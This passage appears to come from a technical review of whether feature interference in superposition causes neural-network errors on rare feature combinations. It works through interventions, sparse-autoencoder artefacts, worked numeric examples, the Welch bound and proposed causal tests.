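Interventions on overlapping features come close to testing whether interference causes errors on rare feature combinations. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) describes experiments that manipulate features unrelated in meaning to a target feature but likely to interfere with it, and measure how the model's expression of the target changes. Similar interventions on tokens, prompts and single neurons test whether a model is more vulnerable at neurons that encode many features. Because the experimenter chooses what to change, this design can give causal evidence that an overlapping feature affects the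 target.

As with an adversarial attack, however, a large effect would not show that ordinary text produces the same error.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and makes features almost perpendicular. If A and B have an overlap of 0.3 and a researcher adds five times A's direction to the activations, B's readout changes by 1.5, which could make B appear present when it is absent. The paper reports that reducing interference makes targeted interventions, such as steering a model by changing one feature, more reliable. This supports the second of the three findings, that overlap affects internal readouts. It does not show how often interference causes errors when nobody intervenes. Training for perpendicular directions may also change which features the dictionary contains, so smaller overlaps may not explain all of the improvement.

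*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) is the closest test of the claim about rare combinations. It ranks combinations of concepts by the interference between their features, reasoning that a model is more likely to make mistakes when it cannot recover the features reliably. The ranking is based on the features being combined, especially the most damaging one, because a bound on the worst overlap anywhere in the layer is a poor guide to a specific case. The paper reports that, after an adjustment for the large-scale structure of the representation, interference predicts how well models handle combinations.

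If that result holds up, it links overlap to wrong outputs but does not show that overlap causes them. Concepts with strong negative overlap may rarely occur together in the training data, and a model could fail on the combination because it was trained on few examples of it.

Some errors on new combinations do not need any overlap. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. Suppose a feature adds up one contribution from each of two numbers and becomes active when the total *f* is above zero. Then

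$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The models studied avoid this with intermediate features for particular pairs of digits. A model without the necessary intermediate feature would make errors on some combinations even if all its feature directions were perpendicular.

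### Interference that the model corrects

Overlap can also change a readout without affecting the output, if later layers remove the false signal. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* looks for signs of this in a model's sensitivity to changes in different directions, which it summarises with an exponent *p*. With *p* = 2, the response is a quadratic form, which cannot favour more directions than the layer has dimensions. A higher value would be consistent with a model that responds differently to feature directions than to other directions even when features outnumber dimensions, as error correction requires.

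In a toy model with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 for directions rotated further away from them. In language models, *p* was about 2.2 for sparse autoencoder directions and about 2.3 for contrastive directions, which come from comparing activations on contrasting inputs. The paper argues that *p* is probably higher for the language models' true features, because the estimated directions are imperfect.

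This evidence is indirect, and the difference from 2 is small, but it gives a reason not to treat every overlap as a likely error. It doesn't show whether the correction works on rare combinations, which add little to the training loss.

### How sparse autoencoders can create or hide interference

Many of these experiments depend on directions from a dictionary, and these directions may differ from the model's own. The synthetic tests could check for this by using the true dictionary, but a large language model has no true dictionary to compare with.

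*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder learns incorrect features when the number of directions it may use for each input is set wrongly. In a toy model with 50 features in 40 dimensions, the learned directions overlapped least when this number roughly matched the true number of active features. A wrong setting can therefore add overlap that the model does not have.

Suppose the model represents features A and B in directions at right angles, but the learned direction for A also contains 0.3 of B's direction. Scaled to length one, the learned direction has an overlap of 0.29 with B's. When only B is present, projecting the activations onto the learned direction gives a false readout of 0.29 for A. A researcher could mistake this for interference in the model, although the model's own directions for A and B do not overlap.

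A poor dictionary can also hide overlap between features. If two features in the model had an overlap of −0.8, one of the nearly random dictionaries that Shi and colleagues mention could make them look almost perpendicular, and its scores would still be good.

Feature splitting, where a dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones, distorts estimates of both overlap and frequency. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no single feature that was active on all of them. If the narrower features have similar directions, they can look like distinct features with severe overlap. Splitting can also make a combination look rarer than it is. Suppose two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, and so occur together once in 10,000. If the dictionary divides each into ten equally common parts, a given part of one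 and a given part of the other occur together once in a million inputs.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a dictionary might contain a feature for cities in the United States that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. On a text about New York, the direction for New York may still carry the information that it is a US city, even though the general feature appears to have been cancelled by interference. The two directions would then overlap because they share a meaning. *Superposition Without Interference?* also cites evidence that a second sparse autoencoder can rebuild many dictionary features from a smaller set, so shared components may be common.

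A dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's later layers still use the unexplained part. If a rare feature is missing from the dictionary, its interference ends up in that part, and a false readout has no visible cause. A researcher might then wrongly attribute the error to a feature that is in the dictionary.

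Reconstruction error can be largest on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitalization. Almost everything in their graph for those words was reconstruction error, so they could not find what had led to the refusal. They note that the prompt was unlike typical text, which probably made the transcoder less accurate. An input with a rare combination of features may cause the same difficulty, even if the language model handles it correctly.

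## Predicting an error from feature geometry and testing the prediction

Even an exact list of overlaps would not be enough to predict which inputs a network gets wrong. The outcome also depends on how the network reads its features and what it does with the readings. Shi and colleagues write a readout with separate readout and feature directions, and Prieto and colleagues include a bias and a ReLU. Combining the two gives the network's estimate of feature A:

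$$\hat{f}_A = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big((v_A \cdot w_A) f_A + \sum_{j \neq A} (v_A \cdot w_j) f_j + b_A\Big)$$

Predicting an error therefore requires the readout direction $v_A$, the values of the overlapping features, the threshold set by the bias, and the other features active on the same input. It also requires the margin of the later decision, which is the difference between the correct answer's score and the next-highest score, because a wrong estimate of A changes the output only if it eliminates that margin.

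### Readout directions and feature directions

Interference in the readout of A depends on the overlaps $v_A \cdot w_j$, but most measurements of superposition give $w_A \cdot w_j$. The two are equal when the network reads A along A's feature direction, as the tied autoencoders do. Otherwise, either can be large while the other is zero.

Suppose a plane contains three feature directions, A at (1, 0), B at (0.6, 0.8) and C at (0, −1). The table shows what each feature, at value 1, contributes to two possible readouts of A.

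| Readout direction for A | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Both readouts return A's full value. The tilted one removes the interference from B but picks up interference from C, although A and C are at right angles. If B were common and C rare, training would favour the tilted readout because it has lower average error. A researcher who looked only at the feature directions would then expect errors from B and none from C, the opposite of what would happen.

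Errors are harder to predict from feature geometry in large models because many neurons and attention heads read the same activations, each along its own direction. Two features can therefore interfere strongly for one neuron and not at all for another. Inaccurate feature directions from a sparse autoencoder add a separate source of error to the prediction.

### A false detection that needs two features

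Suppose a network detects feature A whenever its readout is above 0.5. A is absent, but its readout direction overlaps with feature B by 0.30 and with feature C by 0.35. B and C rarely occur together. Twenty other features are active at value 1, with random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

The overlap between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero, with a variance of 1/4096. Variances of independent terms add, so the twenty features together contribute noise with a standard deviation of

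$$\sqrt{\frac{20}{4096}} \approx 0.07$$

The directions do not change after training, so this noise comes from different inputs activating different sets of twenty features. Its distribution is close to a normal curve. The false detection rate is the share of that curve above the threshold.

| Features present | Average readout of A | Distance from threshold | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
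| Neither B nor C | 0 | 7.2 standard deviations below | Practically none |
| B at value 1 | 0.30 | 2.9 below | 0.2% |
| C at value 1 | 0.35 | 2.1 below | 1.6% |
| B and C at value 1 | 0.65 | 2.1 above | 98% |

The interference from B and C adds up. Each feature alone leaves the average readout below the threshold, but the two together push it above, so the error rate for the pair is not the sum of the separate rates. Testing B and C only on separate inputs would therefore make the network appear to handle both well.

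If B and C are independent and each appears on 1% of inputs, they appear together on 0.01% of inputs, yet those inputs produce about 36% of the false detections that B and C cause. If they appear together a hundred times less often, the joint inputs produce only about 0.5% of the false detections, and training puts little pressure on the model to correct them.

Changing one ingredient at a time shows how much each matters.

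| Change | B only | C only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1.6% | 98% |
| B and C at value 0.5 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 80 other active features instead of 20 | 8% | 14% | 86% |
| Readout tilted to halve its overlap with C | 0.2% | Under 0.001% | 36% |
| Threshold of 0.8 | Practically none | Practically none | 1.6% |

Using the higher threshold to avoid the error makes the network miss A when A is present at a moderate value. If A is present at 0.7 without B or C, the network misses it about 0.2% of the time with a threshold of 0.5 and about 92% of the time with a threshold of 0.8.

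The output error rate can be lower than the 98% false detection rate, because a false detection doesn't always change the answer. If the network subtracts 0.5 from the readout and applies a ReLU, the false value of A is about 0.15. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 and each unit of A raises a wrong answer's score by 3 relative to the correct one. The false detection then reduces the lead by about 0.45, and the output remains correct. With a lead of 0.3, the same false detection would usually change the answer. The change in the lead depends only on the difference between A's effects on the two answers, which is why Stevinson and colleagues used differences between class directions to predict attacks.

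### Why the Welch bound does not identify the inputs that fail

A shortage of dimensions does not force overlaps as large as 0.30, and general lower bounds give no indication of where they will occur.

The Welch bound follows from a short argument about the table of all overlaps, $G = W^\top W$. With *d* directions of length one, the diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of *G* add up to *d*. At most *m* of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in *m* dimensions. The squared entries of *G* add up to the same total as its squared eigenvalues, and that total is smallest when *m* eigenvalues are all equal to $d/m$. It is then $d^2/m$, and subtracting the diagonal entries leaves

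$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \geq \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

Dividing by the $d(d-1)$ off-diagonal entries gives a lower limit on the average squared overlap. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so taking the square root of this limit gives the Welch bound, $\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$.

This bound applies to the whole set of directions, regardless of which feature has which direction. For four features in two dimensions, the total squared overlap must be at least 4. All three arrangements below have exactly that total, but they fail on different inputs.

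| Arrangement | Inputs at risk |
|---|---|
| A opposite B, C opposite D | A with B, or C with D |
| A opposite C, B opposite D | A with C, or B with D |
| A the same as B, C the same as D | Either member of a pair without the other |

Average reconstruction error does not identify the failing inputs either. For a pentagon of uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, Shi and colleagues' formulas give a total squared error of 7.5 times the variance of one feature when a linear decoder reads each feature along its own direction. The best linear decoder reduces the error to 3 times that variance by multiplying every readout by 0.4. This keeps the readouts in the same order, so the absent feature B still has the highest readout when A and C are both fully active.

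*Superposition Without Interference?* connects overlap to the output more directly, by bounding the average output mismatch after someone edits a feature. Under the paper's assumptions, this bound is proportional to the dictionary's mean squared overlap. Because the bound covers only the average, a dictionary with a low mean can still contain a few feature pairs that fail badly.

### A test that could establish cause

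A causal test would add predictions made in advance to the matched controls and interventions suggested earlier:

1. Rank pairs of features by predicted error, using all the ingredients above, before looking at any outputs.
2. Match each high-risk pair with equally rare pairs that have little harmful overlap, and whose individual features are about as common.
3. Test each feature without the other, in otherwise similar inputs.
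4. Remove only the interfering component from failing inputs and run the rest of the network.
5. Repeat the test on networks with different random starts and widths.

Fixing the ranking before testing matters because a layer has so many feature pairs that a researcher could otherwise find a large overlap to explain almost any error. Ranking by connection size alone would be a poor substitute, since the largest weights in the one-layer language model often had little effect.

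The removal step can be very specific. Suppose feature C interferes with the readout of A, and $v_A$ has length one. The researcher subtracts C's contribution along the readout direction:

$$h' = h - f_C \,(v_A \cdot w_C)\, v_A$$

In the worked example, this subtracts $0.35\,v_A$ from the activation vector. The average readout of A falls from 0.65 to 0.30, so false detections should fall from 98% to 0.2%. Adding $0.35\,v_A$ to inputs that contain B but not C should raise the rate from 0.2% to 98%. If the rates did not change roughly as predicted, the proposed explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

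If the network reads C along C's own feature direction, the subtraction also lowers C's readout by $0.35^2$, or about 0.12. It also changes the readouts of other features that overlap with $v_A$. The researcher should therefore test edits of the same size along other directions, and test the main edit on inputs that the network already handles correctly.

Directions of unrelated features would be better for those control edits than random directions, which would make the edits too weak. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* describes tests on six language models in which researchers rotated an early layer's activation vector towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect. Rotations towards directions for concepts such as gender or wealth had more effect than equally large rotations towards random directions.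 A random control edit might therefore leave the output unchanged only because the model responds weakly to random directions.

A prediction must also allow for later layers correcting a small false signal, but the response to individual concept directions is only modestly stronger than the response to mixtures. The exponent of about 2.3 in those tests implies that a push along an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 5% larger than a push along either one alone to produce the same response.

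Repeating the test across widths would show whether errors fall as overlap does, but a wider network may also be better at the task for other reasons. Comparing networks of the same width trained from different random starts avoids that problem. Two such networks may learn from the same data but place different pairs of features in overlapping directions. If interference causes the errors, each network should make more errors on the pairs that overlap more in it than in the other.

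### Combinations the network never learned to handle

The main alternative explanation is that the network reads both features correctly but has not learned what their combination means. For example, two medicines may each be safe alone but dangerous together. A language model that has rarely encountered the pair could recognise both names correctly and still give the wrong advice. Making the two feature directions perpendicular would not correct this error, because the model would still not have learned that the medicines interact.

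Errors on a rare feature combination could come from interference or from a lack of training on that combination, and these explanations are hard to separate. The toy networks gave two features opposite directions because their training data lacked examples of both together, and the same lack of examples would leave a network untrained on the combination. Overlap and error could therefore be correlated even if the overlap caused no errors.

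| Test | If interference causes the error | If the network never learned the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Equally rare pairs with little harmful overlap | Fewer errors | About as many errors |
| Readouts inside the network on failing inputs | A feature is missing, distorted or falsely present | The features are read correctly |
| Removing the interfering component | The error disappears | The error remains |
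| Adding that component without the second feature | The error appears | No such error |
| Networks with different random starts | Errors follow each network's own overlaps | Mostly the same pairs fail |

Testing each feature alone rules out the simpler explanation that the network never learned one of them. It does not distinguish between the two explanations in the table, since both predict that the network will succeed on each feature alone and fail on the pair. Scenes with several objects also need a control for binding errors.

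*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* reports tests of CLIP on ordinary photographs with small pictures of other objects pasted onto them, each covering at most a tenth of the photograph. CLIP recognised the main object less accurately when it and the pasted object seldom appeared together in the training captions, with a gap of 10 percentage points between the top and bottom 5% of pairs. The main object was still in the photograph, so the pasted object affected whether CLIP recognised it, but either explanation could account for this effect.

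The researchers then trained CLIP further on edited photographs, and the gap on new edited photographs fell to 1 point. This drop is consistent with a lack of training having caused the gap, but the added examples could also have changed the feature directions or taught later layers to tolerate the overlap. The extra training barely changed the relationship between rarity and accuracy on a separate set of generated images, which suggests that CLIP had not learned a general way to handle rare pairs.

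The gap on the generated images also persisted in larger models, falling only from 14.8 points in the smallest CLIP model tested to 13.4 in the largest. If crowding in a narrow layer were the main cause, one might expect a larger improvement, though the study did not measure how much the overlaps changed.

A fair comparison must match feature pairs on both how often the two features occur together and how often each one occurs. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* found that performance on equally new combinations still varied with how common the individual objects were.

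### Ranking combinations before testing them

For the ranking in *Adversarial Concept Search*, the researchers estimated a direction for each concept from inputs that did not contain the combination under test, then gave each combination of *n* directions an interference score:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \max_i \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

For two directions, the score is half the size of their overlap. The researchers used the models' outputs on 10% of the examples to choose which layer to measure, so the procedure was not completely blind to performance.

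The score leaves out the sign of the overlap, the network's readout directions, the threshold and the margin, which are most of the ingredients listed above. It could also fail to predict the error in the worked example, because B and C can combine to produce a false detection of A even when they are perpendicular and their score is therefore zero.

The paper justifies the score by assuming that later layers read features imperfectly. If a readout direction is wrong by a vector of length η, the resulting error can be as large as η times the length of the activation vector. Two features at value 1 with overlap *c* produce a vector of length $\sqrt{2+2c}$. That length is 1.41 when the features are perpendicular, 1.90 when *c* is 0.8 and 0.63 when *c* is −0.8. For features with positive values, this argument therefore supports treating positive overlap as risky, but not negative overlap, even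 though the score is the same for both.

The researchers tested the ranking on three tasks. In SCAN, a small network must translate artificial commands, such as "jump twice", into actions. Two-hop questions combine two facts, such as by asking for the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers kept only those where the model answered both component questions correctly. The third task asks for facts in languages other than English.

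The table shows selected results. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when failures cluster near the top of the list. A random ranking has a score about equal to the overall failure rate.

| Task and model | Failure rate | Score of the interference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, width 12, trained on 4% of commands | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, width 8, trained on 16% of commands | 0.234 | 0.257 |
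| Two-hop questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-hop questions, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The ranking was better than chance in nearly every setting, and Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B was the only language result below chance. The ranking is useful for finding difficult test cases, but the interference score predicted individual errors only weakly. On two-hop questions, its correlation with a correct answer was −0.21 for Llama-3.2-3B, so it accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

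That result also depended on the researchers first subtracting the average activation of each broad group of questions. Without this step, the correlation was +0.18, and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. They found that higher interference went with lower accuracy within the groups, but differences between groups hid this pattern in the pooled data. This makes the adjustment reasonable, although a future test should specify the groups in advance.

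Some SCAN controls address the rival explanation. The relationship mostly held among commands with the same number of concepts. In 11 of 13 settings, the interference score also correlated more strongly with correctness than concept frequency or pairwise co-occurrence did. However, SCAN has a small vocabulary, so most word pairs probably appeared often in training. Commands whose words occurred together more often were slightly more likely to fail. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about pairs that almost never occur together in training.

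The researchers trained networks of width 32 on the same SCAN commands from different random starts and kept 75 whose accuracy was below 99%. For each network, they compared its own interference ranking with the rankings from the other 74. If a network's own geometry made no difference, its ranking would come 38th on average, counting from worst to best. The average was 42.07, which chance would rarely produce.

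This is evidence that the geometry contains some information about errors beyond what the training data determine. But the advantage was small, and rankings from other networks often predicted a network's failures as well or better. This could be because the networks arranged features similarly or because they shared gaps in what they learned. For the language models, the researchers lacked the training counts needed to compare equally rare combinations.

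None of these experiments removed the overlap and checked whether the same errors disappeared. *Superposition Without Interference?* comes closer by reducing overlap inside a language model. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions and a penalty on squared overlaps, placed it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and trained the model to work with it on mathematics problems.

Accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems did not change significantly as the penalty brought the directions closer to perpendicular. If overlap between these dictionary features had caused many of the model's errors on such problems, reducing that overlap should have improved accuracy. But the problems were not chosen to include rare feature combinations, and a large improvement on a few unusual inputs could have left the average almost unchanged.
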